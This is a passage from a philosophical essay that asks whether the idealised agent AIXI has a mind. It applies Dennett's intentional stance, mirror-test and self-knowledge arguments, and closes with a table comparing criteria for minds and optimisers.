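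Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires also seems to work for a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that the supposed belief and desire add nothing to the prediction, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing.

The intentional stance suits AIXI much better. Suppose pressing left has given a reward of 1 a thousand times and pressing right has given a reward of 0 a thousand times. An observer can predict, without evaluating the formula, that an AIXI with an ordinary prior will very probably press left again. The other two methods are of little use because exact AIXI has no physical parts, and predicting it from its design would require computing something that no program can compute.

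Dennett discusses imaginary Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see people as having beliefs and desires. Even the Martians would generally need this intentional stance to predict AIXI, because they couldn't calculate its choices. Nobody has observed AIXI, however, so the claim that it is predictable rests on its formula rather than on successful predictions.

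The argument also depends on which universal machine AIXI uses. On the indifference machine, an observer can't predict anything AIXI does from its goal. With the dogma "do nothing", AIXI stays put like the lectern. With a more complicated dogma, an observer could predict AIXI's actions by supposing that it feared punishment, but only after learning the dogma from the machine's definition. Dennett normally ascribes to a system belief in whatever relevant truths its experience has made available. He requires a special story for each false belief, and nothing in AIXI's experience would explain its fear.

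AIXI's connection to the world determines what its beliefs are about. Dennett points out that the same simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank instead of a room's temperature, so its states hardly represent heat. As a system gains more senses and ways to act, fewer interpretations of its states fit. If AIXI sees only its scores in the clone game, there may be no fact about whether its beliefs are about another player or a machine with two buttons. In a robot with cameras and arms, its beliefs could be much more definite.

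Dennett's criterion covers beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks that a mind must also have conscious experience will want more than successful prediction.

### Dogs, mirrors and brains

Yudkowsky complained that AIXI couldn't recognise itself. To decide whether this stops AIXI from being a mind, we can ask whether requiring self-recognition would also exclude creatures that almost everyone agrees have minds.

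In the usual mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's face where the animal can see it only in a mirror. Chimpanzees often touch the mark on their own faces, but dogs generally don't, perhaps partly because they rely more on smell than sight. Still, few people would conclude that dogs have no minds. AIXI could learn to wipe a mark off its robot if doing so brought reward, so it might do better on the test than a dog.

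A stricter requirement, that a mind must know what produces its thoughts, would rule out Aristotle. He certainly had a mind, but he wrongly believed that the heart was the centre of sensation and that the brain cooled the blood.

A critic can reply that Aristotle could have learned about his brain, while AIXI has no hypothesis in which its computer makes its choices. This difference is real, but a dog can't learn that it thinks with its brain either, so having a mind doesn't require being able to learn this. The critic could say that a cleverer dog might learn it, while more computing power wouldn't help AIXI. This shows that AIXI's limitation is unusually deep, but not that it rules out having a mind.

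Dennett suggests a more plausible requirement, arguing that any beings that observe, predict and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires. AIXI does something close to this, because it plans by treating its future self as a rational agent, much as someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would. Unlike the embedded agents, it can't also treat its future self as a physical mechanism.

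The missing self-model is therefore a weak reason to say that AIXI isn't a mind. AIXI's exhaustive search is a better reason for anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on how an agent reaches its answers. The table applies each criterion to the AIXI formula, to a machine that approximates it, and to a machine that looks up AIXI's exact actions in a stored list.

| Criterion | Formula | Approximating machine | Lookup machine |
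|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: selects among options | Yes | Yes, if it searches | No |
| Optimiser: controls its environment | As well as its prior allows | As well as its model and search allow | As well as AIXI |
| Optimiser: Flint's definition | No, because it isn't physical | Yes, if it reliably reaches the same few results | Yes, on the same condition |
| Mind: Block's richness of processing | Unclear | Depends on how it works | No |
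| Mind: no exponential explosion | No | Possibly | No, if the size of the table counts |
| Mind: Dennett's intentional stance | Yes, if beliefs and goals predict its actions | Yes, on the same condition | Same answer as for the formula |
| Mind: can see its body as the source of its choices | No | No, if it keeps AIXI's boundary | No |
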